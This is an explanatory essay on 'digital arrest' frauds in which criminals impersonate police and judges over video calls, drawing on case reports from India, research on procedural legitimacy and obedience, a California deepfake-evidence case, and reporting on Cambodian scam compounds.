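# AI-generated imitations of official procedure and their effect on trust in institutions

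## What makes an official procedure binding, and what it means to imitate one

An official procedure is a fixed series of steps, such as notice, hearing and decision, through which an institution exercises its authority. Courts, police forces and tax offices all use such procedures, and people who receive a summons or a warrant usually comply without meeting the person who signed it. Criminals, and in some cases state agents, now imitate these procedures by sending false court notices, forging judges' orders and staging entire hearings over video calls. Generative AI, which produces text, images, speech or video on request, makes many of the materials cheaper to produce, but human actors still play the judges and officers in many of the best-documented cases.

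A case from Mumbai shows what such an imitation involves. On 18 August 2025 a 68-year-old woman answered a call from a man who offered to connect her to the city's Colaba police station. According to her police complaint, as reported in Bar and Bench's *Mumbai woman loses ₹3.71 crore in ‘Judge Chandrachud’ digital arrest scam*, a second man then told her over WhatsApp video that someone had used her national identity number to open a bank account and launder 60 million rupees through it. He forbade her to tell anyone. Another caller asked her to write two or three pages about her life so that he could judge her character. Then a man in what looked like judicial dress appeared on screen as "Judge Chandrachud", the surname of a former Chief Justice of India. He questioned her, heard her deny the charge, told her that her bail was rejected and left the call. The callers said she had to prove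 her innocence by moving 90 to 95 percent of her holdings into "secure" accounts for verification. She sent 37.1 million rupees, roughly $420,000. The fraud ended on 13 October, eight weeks after the first call, according to PTI's *Digital arrest Woman loses Rs 3.71 cr one held in Gujarat* (2025). Indian police call such frauds "digital arrests" because the victims believe that they are in custody and must stay on the line.

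### What a procedure adds to a command

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) distinguished three grounds on which people obey authority without an immediate threat of force: tradition, a leader's personal charisma, and legality. Courts and police forces claim legal authority. Under it, people obey a command because rules give an office the power to issue it and because the person in that office keeps within the rules. They owe obedience to the office, so a new judge has the same powers as the one she replaces. As a result, people who receive a command seldom know the official and have to infer the office from papers, uniforms and rooms, which are all an imitator needs to supply.

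Weber said less about why people accept a particular decision that goes against them, a problem the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann took up in a 1969 book on legitimation through procedure. Modern institutions make far too many decisions for anyone to agree with each one on its merits, so Luhmann described legitimacy as a general readiness to accept decisions before knowing what they will be. In his view, procedures create this readiness by getting people to take part. Each party has a reason to do so because the outcome is open at the start. Taking part means accepting a role, such as defendant or witness, and speaking within it. By the time the decision comes, the losers have answered the questions and treated the judge as a judge, so they can no longer easily object to the whole procedure. Luhmann thought they did not need to be persuaded, as long as their protest found no support among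 other people.

The Mumbai woman went through much the same sequence. She wrote the account of her life, answered questions and denied the charge, and with each step she treated the man on the screen as a court. But she lacked Luhmann's wider public, because the callers had sworn her to secrecy, so nobody around her could point out that no such hearing exists.

The American psychologist Tom Tyler used surveys to study the same problem. For *What Is Procedural Justice?*, he interviewed 652 citizens who had recently dealt with the police or the courts, and found that the perceived fairness of the procedure had a major influence on their satisfaction and on their opinion of the authorities. Tyler and Yuen Huo later questioned 1,656 people in Los Angeles and Oakland, of whom 239 had dealt with a court. They used regression analysis, which estimates how much each factor matters while holding the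 others constant. In explaining people's willingness to accept a court's decision, the fairness of the procedure had a weight of 0.68, compared with 0.20 for the fairness of the outcome. Whether the outcome favoured the person had a weight of −0.11, so winning did not make people more willing to accept the decision.

Tyler found that four qualities make a procedure seem fair. People want voice (the chance to tell their side before anyone decides), neutrality (an official who applies rules consistently and explains them), respect, and an official whose motives they trust. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, an article in the Albany Law Review, traced the standing of courts most strongly to whether judges seem trustworthy and concerned, which counted for more than voice or neutrality.

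People accept a decision as binding because they believe that a recognised and fair procedure produced it, an effect usually called procedural legitimacy. Interviews are weak evidence for this, since people who have already complied may describe the process favourably afterwards, but behaviour also supports it. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews data from civil litigants in American federal courts who could accept or reject an arbitrator's award. Their choices were more closely related to their judgement of the procedure (0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20).

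MacCoun also warned that if people respond to dignity and a hearing, an authority can offer both with little effort to distract them from a poor result. He describes an injury case in which the lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that the client would refuse it without a hearing. The judge put on his robe and had her give her account from the witness stand, in a courtroom with no jury or audience, and she then accepted the deal. Although the judge and court were real, the hearing was a kind of show. MacCoun compares such episodes with the way confidence tricksters, as described in the sociologist Erving Goffman's 1952 essay, "cool the mark out" by helping the victim accept the loss and go home quietly.

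Researchers did not design any of these studies to examine fraud, so applying them to false hearings is an inference. Some of the experiments that MacCoun reviews fit closely, though. They found that people rely on fair treatment most when they do not know whether they can trust an authority, and anyone who meets an unfamiliar officer on a screen is in that position. Fear was plainly a major factor in Mumbai too, and the Indian police officer Ashish (2026) calls it the criminal's greatest weapon in *Digital arrest*. But fear alone does not explain why the callers included an essay on her character and a bail hearing. They more likely did so because the hearing made payment look sensible, since people expect a court, unlike a robber, to return an innocent person's money.

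### Why a judge's words bind and an actor's do not

Weber, Luhmann and Tyler help to explain why people accept decisions. The British philosopher J. L. Austin gives the clearest account of a separate matter, whether a decision exists at all. In *How To Do Things with Words*, he observed that some sentences perform an act instead of describing something, and he called them performative utterances. His examples include saying "I do" at a wedding and leaving a watch to a brother in a will. In the appropriate circumstances, using these words is what marries the speaker or bequeaths the watch. Verdicts and summonses are also performative. When a judge pronounces a defendant guilty, the defendant becomes a convict in law, and a summons creates a duty to attend.

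Austin held that an act such as naming a ship takes effect only if there is an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, the people and the occasion are right for it, and the participants carry it out correctly and completely. If one of these conditions fails, the act misfires, and Austin called the result void rather than false. He imagined a man who smashes the bottle against a new ship and names it the *Mr. Stalin*, although nobody had appointed him to do so. The ship does not get that name. For a similar reason, an actor who passes sentence on a stage does not send anyone to prison. Insincerity, in Austin's view, does not make an act void. A person who makes a promise without meaning to keep it has abused the procedure, but has still promised.

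The false judge in Mumbai held no judicial office, and the custody he claimed to supervise does not exist in Indian law. As Ashish explains, there is no legal procedure called "digital arrest", a point that the Rajasthan High Court made in January 2025. The bail ruling was therefore as void as one made in a play, but the fraud depended on a listener who, unlike a theatre audience, believed that the conditions for a valid ruling had been met.

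### Four different wrongs

Four different acts can look alike to the person subjected to them: impersonating an official, staging a procedure, putting false evidence into a real procedure, and running a real procedure unlawfully.

Impersonation alone attaches an official's name to a command without imitating the procedure that would make it binding. In April 2017 Sukesh Chandrasekhar was in police custody in Delhi on a corruption charge. According to Bar and Bench's *Conman Sukesh Chandrasekhar convicted for impersonating Supreme Court judge to secure bail*, he got hold of a constable's phone and called the judge hearing his case. One voice posed as a Supreme Court judge's secretary. A second claimed to be that judge, told her to grant Chandrasekhar bail immediately and threatened her career. She knew which steps were missing, and she contacted the Supreme Court, spoke to the judge's actual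 private secretary and learned that the office had made no such call. The Delhi court that convicted Chandrasekhar remarked that "Orders are passed in courtrooms, not dictated over clandestine telephone calls."

A fabricated proceeding imitates the steps of official procedure through a hearing, interrogation or arrest that is staged live with a victim and that no institution has authorised. In Delhi High Court's *Oma Kant Gupta versus State of NCT of Delhi* (2026), the complainant said that callers had sent her a purported Supreme Court order over WhatsApp in March 2025. A man posing as a judge then told her on a group video call that there was a warrant against her. She transferred about 11 million rupees. The High Court refused advance bail to a man whose account had received 3 million of it, and quoted the Supreme Court's view that forging judicial orders "strikes at the very foundation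 of public trust in the judicial system". That view concerns what forgery puts at risk, and judges are not well placed to measure whether trust has fallen.

Familiarity with real courts does not always protect people from impostors. Rediff's *Second Arrest In Digital Arrest Fraud Case* (2026) describes a 90-year-old retired judge who lost 25 million rupees. Men posing as federal investigators and a central bank manager allegedly kept the judge under "digital arrest" for 15 days. Because of the judge's age, the case may be better evidence about elderly victims than about judges.

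The situation is different when the court is genuine and a party gives it false evidence. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, the plaintiffs represented themselves. In March 2025 they asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and filed videos that appeared to show a witness named Geri Haas. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes Judge Victoria Kolakowski's order at length. She doubted the videos because the face lacked expression, the footage looped, and the mouth did not match the words. The accent, cadence and gestures also differed from those in a recording that appeared genuine. The videos were deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered video, images or audio that show a real person, or a convincing invented one, doing or saying something that did not happen. The plaintiffs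 tried to blame Haas, but the file data listed a phone too old to run Apple's own AI tools.

Judge Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to explain themselves, held a hearing in September that they did not attend, and dismissed their case. She declined to refer them for prosecution. Legal Tech News' *Alameda County Judge Says Plaintiff Used AI-Generated Fake Evidence, Tosses Case* (2025) quotes her as wanting to show the public that the court has "zero tolerance" for deepfake evidence. TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* reports that she refused to reconsider in early November.

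A working court has ways to catch a fake that a victim alone on a video call does not, but they are limited. Kolakowski suspected other exhibits as well, and wrote that she lacked the time, funding and technical expertise to settle whether they were authentic. Heaton, Cleary and Navin, in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, call the Mendones video primitive and note that anyone with a cheap subscription can now make a better one in moments. They also relay a scenario from another California judge, Erica Yew. Someone presents a forged vehicle title to a county clerk, who enters it in the records. The forger then asks for a certified copy, which would be a genuine official document with false contents.

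Real officials can also break their own rules. Indian law, in Ashish's summary, requires the police to tell arrested people the grounds for arrest, inform a relative or other nominated person, and allow them to meet a lawyer during interrogation. The police cannot ordinarily hold anyone for more than 24 hours without judicial authority. A real officer who breaks these rules acts unlawfully. But in most legal systems, a flawed order from a competent court still binds until a higher court sets it aside, whereas an impostor's order never binds anyone, even if it contains no errors.

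The line may be harder for the victim to see. Ashish thinks fraudsters exploit public trust in law enforcement. The journalist Srinivas Kodali, speaking to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, pointed instead to how corrupt people believe the everyday police to be. If Kodali is right, misconduct by real officers makes the imitation easier to believe, because an officer who asks for money on a video call is not acting out of character. Both views can be true, since a person may accept that the police have power over her without thinking them honest.

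### Recognising the genuine court

Imitations of a court, however many there are, do not change its jurisdiction or the validity of its judgments, but they can stop people from recognising the real court. All the accounts above assume that people can recognise a real proceeding. Someone who cannot may obey a false judge or ignore a real summons. The central question about these imitations is how often their existence leads people to ignore real summonses, which depends on what people believe rather than on the law.

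People have mostly recognised official acts by outward signs, which were useful because they were hard to copy. A convincing seal required an engraver. A uniform required a tailor, and its wearer risked arrest in public. A plausible case number required knowing roughly how a registry numbers its files, and a page of legal wording required training or a good model to copy from. A courtroom required a building and a staff. Forgers always managed some of these, but few could manage them all at once.

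A video call removes much of that expense. An impostor needs only the top half of a uniform and enough of a courtroom to fill the camera's view, and people who know that real courts now hear cases remotely have less reason to find the setting odd. A document sent to a phone needs only an image of a seal. Even so, the imitation can be crude. *Indian textile baron duped with fake Supreme Court hearing, document shows* (Chaturvedi, 2024) reports that S. P. Oswal, the 82-year-old chairman of a large Indian textile group, lost $830,000 in 2024 after a false Supreme Court hearing on Skype. According to LawChakra's *Fraudsters Impersonate CJI Chandrachud in Fake Virtual Courtroom*, Oswal never saw the judge's face but heard him talking and banging a hammer on the table. Judges in India do not ordinarily use gavels, but the sound matched a popular idea of a court, which was apparently enough to convince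 him.

Other groups stage more elaborate imitations. Chaturvedi notes that in May 2024 the Indian government warned the public about callers in police uniform who worked from studios modelled on police stations and government offices.

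## How a fabricated hearing works, from the first call to the payment

The uniforms and sets support a script that changes little from one victim to the next. A caller reports a problem, someone claiming to be more senior takes over, official-looking papers arrive, and the callers order the victim to stay on camera and tell nobody. A supposed judge may then appear, and finally the callers ask for money so that they can "verify" it. One of the fullest accounts comes from an elderly couple in Ambala, in the northern Indian state of Haryana, who wrote to the Supreme Court after losing their savings in September 2025.

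### The Ambala case

*The Digital Arrest Scam That Made India's Supreme Court Take Note* (Jain, 2025) describes the case of Harish and Shashi Sachdeva, retired government employees who went to their bank to correct a mistaken payment. The 15,000 rupees (about $170) was meant for their son-in-law, Vikram Kumar, but had gone to a stranger called Vikram Singh. Shortly afterwards, a caller told them that someone was misusing their national identity number and that they were key suspects in a money-laundering case worth 11 billion rupees. It is unclear whether the callers knew about the visit. They may have had leaked customer data, which the head of an Indian cyber-awareness foundation described to Jain as a common source of targets. Or they may have been phoning many people and reached the couple soon after the visit by chance.

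The callers used fake official documents. The Supreme Court of India's *In Re* (2025) lists a "Freeze Order" that cited India's money-laundering statute, and an "Arrest Order" with a court stamp and the stamp of an officer of the Enforcement Directorate, the federal agency that investigates money laundering. Both were dated 3 September, the day the fraud began. A "Surveillance Order" bore forged judges' signatures, and the callers also invented proceedings in the Bombay High Court. The Free Press Journal's *Matter Of Grave Concern* reports that Shashi, 73, said they showed her a Supreme Court order with Sanjiv Khanna's signature. Khanna is a real former Chief Justice, but he had retired that May.

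For most of the next two weeks the callers watched the couple over Skype. "We had to take permission for every little thing," Harish told Jain, including going to the bathroom. He could still leave the house, but when he went to a neighbour's home for a prayer service for a friend who had died, the callers timed him to the second. They knew when he bought milk and which rickshaw driver he had spoken to. They also threatened the couple's granddaughter. The Sachdevas sold their gold and sent the proceeds along with their savings. They believe the callers themselves messaged the couple's daughter after seeing that nothing was left. On 16 September she helped her parents switch off the phone.

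Some press reports put the loss at 1.05 crore rupees (10.5 million) and others at 1.5 crore (15 million). The Supreme Court's order puts it at 10.55 million rupees, about $120,000, sent in several bank transfers.

### What each step copies

The first call imitates an authority telling someone that it has begun an inquiry. In Ambala and Mumbai the callers spoke of a misused identity number, and in Delhi of bank accounts under court-ordered surveillance. Other callers cite a SIM card or a parcel. Shweta Arya, who worked in Gurgaon, near Delhi, heard from "customs" in 2023 that officers had found a parcel of hers containing 16 passports and 58 debit cards. Innocent people cannot easily rule out such stories, because a stranger could have opened an account in their name without their knowledge. They also have a reason to help, since the police should be on their side if a thief used their identity.

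The caller then passes the victim to someone more senior, as happened in Mumbai. In Delhi a self-described surveillance officer added a supposed officer of the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), the federal investigative police, to the call. Transfers seem plausible because real cases move between agencies and real switchboards transfer calls. If the victim hung up and dialled the station herself, she would reach a real officer and the fraud would end. When she accepts the transfer instead, she believes she has reached the police without having called them. Each new speaker also repeats the previous one's story, so several officials seem to agree.

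Some details come from real events. The callers in Mumbai and Delhi spoke of an account at Canara Bank, a large state-owned bank. Bar and Bench reports that the Mumbai callers also sent a document claiming that police had arrested a man named Naresh Goyal in the same case. The Enforcement Directorate had in fact arrested a Naresh Goyal, the founder of Jet Airways, in 2023 over loans from Canara Bank. A victim who searched for the name online would have found news that seemed to confirm the story.

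Forged papers copy the written orders that courts and agencies use to act on people at a distance. Nirali Bhatia, a psychologist specialising in online behaviour, told Jain that panic sets in once people can apparently "validate" a caller's claim with documents. The copying need not be exact. The Ambala freeze order had the reference EC/IRA/BZO-I/02/2025, which looks like a garbled version of the Enforcement Directorate's case numbers, which begin with ECIR. The surveillance order, with its judges' signatures, could make strangers watching a couple through the couple's own phone look like agents of the state instead of criminals.

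The order to stay on camera imitates custody, and the order to tell nobody imitates the confidentiality of an investigation. In Delhi, the callers told the complainant not to speak to anyone or leave her house without their permission. Bhatia thinks this isolation also magnifies the fear. The confinement is almost entirely psychological. Harish Sachdeva attended a prayer service with neighbours, any of whom might have told him that he was not under arrest, and then returned to the call at home.

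Obedience does not explain everything victims do on these calls, though. Arya told Jain that the callers took control of her phone, so she could not hang up. They read the passcodes her bank sent and approved the transfers when its automated system rang to confirm them. She stayed on Skype for eight days.

The false hearing copies a bail application or a court's review of a warrant. An "officer" had assured the Mumbai woman that she would get bail quickly if she was innocent, but "Judge Chandrachud" refused it, since granting bail would have ended the emergency. In Delhi, the false judge announced a non-bailable warrant. Either ruling closes the lawful way out, so payment seems the only one left. The term "non-bailable" also helps the fraud. In Indian law it means that release is at the court's discretion rather than a right, but most people probably take it to mean no release at all.

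The scam may not need a hearing. The Ambala callers posed as judicial authorities, but Harish's account focused on the documents and the surveillance. Any hearing usually comes after the victim has spent time under surveillance. New Media Comm's *PM Modi Cautions Against Digital Arrest Scams* reports that men posing as CBI officers watched S. P. Oswal, the textile chairman, over Skype for two days, and that one of the gang issued a false order as the Chief Justice.

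The demand for money copies the state's power to secure property that may come from crime. The Mumbai callers told the woman to use RTGS, the Indian system for large bank transfers, and presented the payment as a temporary deposit rather than a fine or a bribe. In an order of 1 December 2025, the Supreme Court of India recorded a definition of digital arrest in which victims believe they owe money to a government authority. That does not fit the Mumbai case, where the woman thought officials would inspect her wealth and return it. The demand also conflicts with the callers' own papers. A real freezing order stops money from leaving an account, so an agency that had frozen someone's savings would not tell that person to transfer them.

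The Delhi judgment shows how quickly the deposit can disappear. The complainant made her first transfer, of 3 million rupees, on 18 March 2025, three days after the first call. According to the Delhi High Court, the money went on to several other accounts the same day, leaving a balance of 6,722 rupees. Four other fraud complaints concerned the same account. The man whose firm held it said that hackers had taken over his e-mail and that he was a victim himself. The complainant reported the fraud on 23 March. The promise to return the money also gives the gang more time, because a victim who expects to get it back has little reason to report its loss.

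In several cases the fraud ended when somebody outside the call reached the victim, or when the callers went too far. Arya's friend reached her by phone and told her how to disconnect. The Sachdevas' daughter helped them. The Mumbai woman had no such help, and she went to the police only after the callers had asked for more money, made excuses for not returning the first transfers and threatened her with arrest again.

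### What the law of arrest requires

An arrest under Indian law differs from this, although telling the two apart takes more knowledge than a short public warning can give. *Section 43 in Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, 2023*, part of India's code of criminal procedure since July 2024, requires an arresting officer to touch or confine the person's body, unless the person submits to custody "by word or action". The law ordinarily presumes that a woman submits once an officer tells her of the arrest. This rule spares people who come quietly from physical handling, and it presupposes a real officer who can take them into custody. It does not let police arrest a woman by telephone, although a frightened reader could take it that way.

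The officer must also state the offence in full immediately. If the offence is bailable, Section 47 requires the officer to tell the person that she may be released on bail and can arrange sureties, people who stand guarantee for her. None of these rules require a suspect to move her savings. The duty to inform a relative is probably the easiest safeguard for a layperson to use, because fake officers forbid their victims from telling relatives.

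Even a real investigation often involves no arrest. When officers reasonably suspect a person but do not need to detain them, they must send a written notice to appear. The Supreme Court of India explained in *Satender Kumar Antil versus Central Bureau of Investigation and Anr* (2025) that a person who complies with the notice cannot be arrested for that offence unless the police record specific reasons. In the script, by contrast, the more a victim cooperates, the longer the callers hold her and the more they ask for.

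That judgment concerned how the police may deliver such notices. Haryana, the Sachdevas' own state, had asked for permission to send them electronically. It argued that a notice only tells someone to join an investigation, and that electronic delivery would save public resources and make notices harder to evade. The court refused because a person who ignores a notice may lose their liberty. Roy's *No WhatsApp notices* dates the ruling to 16 July 2025, seven weeks before the Sachdevas received forged orders over WhatsApp. Haryana presumably asked for this permission because its police found such messages useful, so people there may not have thought it odd to receive official papers on a phone.

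The court also listed official procedures that may lawfully be carried out electronically. A judge may issue an electronic summons with only an image of the court's seal. Trials and inquiries may take place by video, and the code includes the "execution" of warrants among the steps that may be electronic. The judges held that these permissions cover only steps that do not affect a person's liberty. The blanket rule from Ashish, that digital arrest does not exist, is much easier to remember. Without it, a person would have to know that a summons with an image of a seal may be valid, that a police notice sent the same way is not, and that a court may hold a hearing by video but nobody can be arrested that way.

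### Why people obey a stranger

The threat of prison explains much of why victims comply, but people also obey strangers who cannot punish them. The best-known evidence comes from *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), in which the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited 40 men from the New Haven area for what they thought was a study of memory. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher". The "learner", an accountant trained for the part, sat strapped to a chair in the next room. For each wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next of 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. If a man hesitated, an experimenter in a grey coat used up to four set phrases, ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on."

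The men were free to stop, and they kept their fee either way. All 40 went to 300 volts, when the learner pounded on the wall, and 26 went on to 450. Fourteen Yale psychology students who read a description of the experiment had predicted, on average, that 1.2 percent would reach 450 volts. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered as they continued, so visible distress did not mean that they were about to stop.

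Like Milgram's obedience experiment, digital arrest raises its demands gradually, from a request to stay on the line to a short essay or a question about bank balances. Milgram's variations on the experiment are more useful, because they show how different conditions affected obedience. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled 21 of these variations, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 percent went to the maximum voltage. The table gives a few of the conditions.

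| Condition | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Experimenter stays in the room (baseline) | 25 of 40 |
| Experimenter is called away and leaves a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter is called away and leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters contradict each other | 4 of 20 |
| Shabby office in an industrial town, not Yale | 19 of 40 |

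In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell sharply when the experimenter left the room, which may be why fraudsters insist on an open video call rather than the phone alone. It fell further when other people refused to go on, and the fraudsters' order to tell nobody keeps away anyone who might object. Two experimenters who disagreed with each other lost most of their authority, whereas the supposed officers on a digital arrest call all tell the same story. The prestige of the setting seems to have mattered less, since it was not among the eight influences that Haslam and colleagues found to be statistically reliable. If that holds for fraud, a gavel banged on a Skype call may work nearly as well as an elaborate courtroom set.

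These comparisons are limited because most of Milgram's conditions had 40 participants or fewer. His participants also harmed somebody else, whereas victims of digital arrest harm themselves and think they are protecting their families. Haslam and colleagues cite archival work that found troubling gaps between Milgram's account of his methods and what he did, and they note that scholars still dispute whether "obedience" is the right word. The variations are therefore more useful for identifying what weakens a false authority than for estimating how many people would give in to one.

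A uniform can itself make people more likely to comply. In *The Social Power of a Uniform* (Bickman, 1974), an experimenter dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard stopped people in the street and asked them to pick up a paper bag, give a stranger a dime for parking, or move away from a bus stop. Accounts of the figures vary. Put This On's *The Roots And Perception Of Police Uniforms* gives 19 percent compliance for the civilian and 38 percent for the guard across all three requests, while Coglode's *We have a strong tendency to comply with those in charge* gives 33 and 89 percent for the dime alone. In both, the guard's uniform at least doubled compliance, although a guard has no legal power to make a passer-by pay for someone else's parking.

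In a second experiment, Bickman varied whether the guard stayed to watch, and it made no difference to compliance. He concluded that people complied because they thought the guard had a right to ask. This seems to conflict with Milgram's finding that obedience fell when the experimenter left the room. The size of the demand may explain the difference, since handing over a dime takes a few seconds, whereas Milgram's participants had to keep doing something they hated. Digital arrest is closer to Milgram's experiment. A uniform may be enough to get a victim to answer questions, but keeping her obedient for two weeks takes constant supervision.

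### Who falls for it

Educated people also fall for these frauds, contrary to a common view. One victim was a retired judge in Rajasthan, apparently the 90-year-old already mentioned. According to Rediff's *Digital Arrest Scam* (2026), a caller linked him to hawala (informal money transfer) payments in connection with the 2019 suicide bombing that killed 40 paramilitary police officers in Kashmir's Pulwama district. A doctor in the northern city of Lucknow lost 8.5 million rupees in May 2024 to a man posing as a CBI officer, and Jain reports that a court later sent the man to prison. These cases cannot show how the risk varies with education, because newspapers are more likely to report a fraud when the victim is a judge.

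An American experiment gives better evidence on that point. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) invented an agency, the "US Retirement Protection Task Force", and tried to reach 644 people, with an average age of 85.6, from a long-running study of ageing in Chicago. They sent letters and e-mails about suspicious activity on each person's benefits file, and a live agent phoned everyone up to twice. Of the participants, 68.5 percent neither answered nor called back, 15.1 percent spoke to the agent but were suspicious, and 16.4 percent went along without suspicion or gave away personal information. This last group made up slightly more than half of the 203 people who spoke to the agent.

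Those who went along had slightly more education than the sceptics (16.4 years against 15.7), but the difference could easily be chance. The groups also did not differ reliably in how trusting or lonely they were. The sceptics did better on financial literacy (80 against 73 percent), and fewer of them had dementia (4 against 14 percent). When Yu and colleagues excluded everyone with dementia, the gaps in cognition and financial literacy were no longer statistically significant, but the participants who went along still knew the least about scams. General education therefore did not seem to protect people, while specific knowledge of fraud seemed to help somewhat.

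The experiment copied only the opening call of a digital arrest. Nobody threatened the participants or asked them for money, and some of the people counted as going along gave no information. Yu and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, since real fraudsters use the names of real agencies. But the participants had let researchers test them every year, so they may be more willing than most people to talk to an official-sounding stranger. They were also mostly white American women, so the percentages do not transfer to India.

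Outsiders tend to underestimate how strongly a false authority works on other people. The Yale students underestimated obedience by a factor of about fifty. The college students who answered Bickman's questionnaires did not rate the guard as more powerful or more legitimate than the milkman, although pedestrians obeyed the guard far more often. People who only imagine such a call are likely to make the same mistake and conclude that the victim was a fool. That belief harms victims. When Arya went to the police, she says, officers told her that it was her own fault, and she needed 20 days to get her complaint registered. Shame had already helped to keep her at home during the fraud.

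Public warnings about digital arrests did not protect everyone. According to a written answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of India's Parliament, the Prime Minister had discussed the fraud in his radio broadcast on 27 October 2024, and telephone companies were playing callers a cybercrime warning seven or eight times a day. Yet in March 2025 a caller told the Delhi complainant that she was under "digital arrest", the name the government had been using for the fraud, and she believed him. The Sachdevas lost their savings six months later. These cases cannot show how many other people hung up because of a warning. Arya's case suggests another difficulty, because she guessed at once that the call was a scam but stayed on the line to see where it would lead.

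## Where the imitations are made: scam compounds

Many of the false officers in these frauds call from scam compounds, guarded sites where fraud groups rent space and run large operations, often with trafficked people among the staff. The best-known compounds are in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, and most are run by Chinese-led gangs. The fraud is older than these sites. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Digital Arrests Are Not Uniquely Indian* (2026), Taiwanese gangs were posing as prosecutors and police a decade before the fraud spread in India, and Philippine police raided their call centres as early as 2014. The compounds gave the gangs enough space and labour to imitate the police of many countries from a single site.

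### What reporters found at Royal Hill

The best-documented site is the Royal Hill Resort and Casino in O'Smach, a Cambodian town on the Thai border. The Thai military bombed it in December 2025, during a brief border conflict, and has occupied it since. In early February 2026, the military took journalists and international observers through the abandoned buildings.

The Associated Press's *Images show abandoned belongings and mock police stations* (2026) describes mock police stations and uniforms from at least seven countries: China, Australia, India, Indonesia, Vietnam, Singapore and Brazil. One room copied a Vietnamese bank branch, with service counters, banners and a waiting area. Dozens of rooms held wooden booths lined with foam to keep out noise, along with scripts in several languages and lists of names and phone numbers. The brackets for hard drives were empty, so the people who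 fled probably took the most useful evidence with them.

Some of the decoration was elaborate. Faulder and Kobayashi, in *Thailand reveals a Cambodian scam center*, photographed a fake Shanghai police station with posters urging suspects to confess and a "tiger chair", which is made for interrogations. The Indian section had a portrait of Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister. But a genuine Chinese police tunic lay in the mock Singapore police station. Either someone had left it in the wrong room or the gang did not expect victims to look closely.

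The searchers also found Australian Federal Police logos and signs, and a script for posing as its officers. The script follows much the same steps as the Mumbai and Ambala calls, including a "confidentiality agreement" and check-ins every four hours. The Australian Federal Police's *The sophisticated script Cambodian scammers used to pose as AFP officers* (2026) adds that the site held personal details of about 300 potential Australian victims, whom Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre warned by text message.

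Reporters could check only a few of the documents. Reuters' *Scammers' abandoned Cambodia compound exposes brutality and banality of fraud* (2026) describes how they authenticated one, a profile of a 73-year-old Japanese retiree that listed his phone number and bank balance. They contacted him, and he said someone had called late in 2025, claimed to be from an electricity company and threatened to cut off his power. He sent no money but gave away personal information, some of which was in the document. His account is good evidence that the document records a real call, although the caller posed as a power company employee rather than the police.

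Another document contained details of a cryptocurrency wallet. Nick Smart of Crystal Intelligence, a firm that traces such payments, examined the wallet for Reuters and found transactions with gambling sites and with places that turn cryptocurrency into cash. These transactions are consistent with money laundering but do not connect the wallet to any particular victim.

### Evidence shown by an army

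Thailand had a reason to show reporters the worst of the site, because its troops are on Cambodian soil and a compound full of fake police stations makes their presence easier to defend. Jacob Sims, a Harvard fellow who has written a report on state-abetted crime in Cambodia, told Faulder and Kobayashi that Thailand had used Cambodia's reputation to win support for its aggression, and that the press tours were part of that. Cambodia called Royal Hill a hotel that Thailand had occupied by force. In September 2026, after another Thai tour, Agence Kampuchea Presse's *When “Anti-Scam” Becomes a Political Narrative* (2026) urged journalists to ask whose territory they were standing on.

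That question concerns sovereignty, and even if Thailand is wrong to hold the site, it could be right about what happened there. Several pieces of evidence make it unlikely that the army staged the rooms. Apart from the Japanese retiree's evidence, Pornpen Aimhun, a Thai woman, said that a false job advertisement took her to Royal Hill in 2022 and that guards watched her while she took part in a police-impersonation fraud. Another person who reported being trafficked there supported her account. In 2024, well before the fighting, Cambodian publishers reported that foreigners were confined in the casino compound. The US State Department's trafficking report for that year also named O'Smach as a centre of abuses.

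The best check on the Thai army's account is a press tour that Cambodia itself gave in February 2026. Its authorities showed reporters a casino complex in the southern province of Kampot, with large workrooms, booths for phone calls and a fake Indian police station. A social media post reproduced by NDTV (2026) lists Indian flags, pictures of Gandhi and the logo of the CBI, whose officers the callers in Delhi and Lucknow had claimed to be. Thailand had no part in the tour, so the Thai army is not the only source for fake police stations in Cambodian compounds.

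The estimate that about 3,000 people lived or worked inside Royal Hill's fence comes from Thai officials, who also say that Cambodian forces flew drones and fired from the casino buildings. Cambodia's information minister rejects the claim of military use. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *When Fraud Becomes Frontline* warns that the Thai account of the compounds' role in the war "serves its own narrative".

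### Landlords, tenants and callers

The papers at Royal Hill describe a business with several layers. In July 2026, Reuters' *Cambodian tycoon was landlord to Chinese scammers and human traffickers* identified the landlord as Lim Heng Group, a gambling company controlled by the tycoon Lim Heng. In a March 2024 lease, the casino rented three buildings to a Chinese national for two years. The Star's *Cambodian casino empire tied to border scam compound*, which reports more of the same investigation, gives the rent as $200,000 a month. A building of similar size in a wealthy part of the capital, Phnom Penh, was on offer for $25,000. An architect compared the lease with satellite images and found three structures that matched it.

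A tenant who pays eight times the capital's price in a remote border town is probably paying for more than floor space. Sophal Ear, an Arizona State University professor who studies Cambodian politics, said that operations of this size need land, buildings and protection. Lim Heng holds a royal title equivalent to a duke and has appeared at social events with senior generals. Reuters found no evidence that the group was directly involved in fraud or trafficking. But the group had reason to know of the allegations by September 2024, when its representative filed a complaint against two of the publishers that had reported on the confined foreigners.

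Below the landlord were managers, whom Reuters could not identify. They sublet space to separate fraud groups for several thousand dollars a month each, and some of the groups had fallen behind on the rent. The managers also barred food deliveries that could bring in outsiders, ordered anti-riot drills and forbade workers to walk around shirtless. One notice prohibited unspecified "illegal activity".

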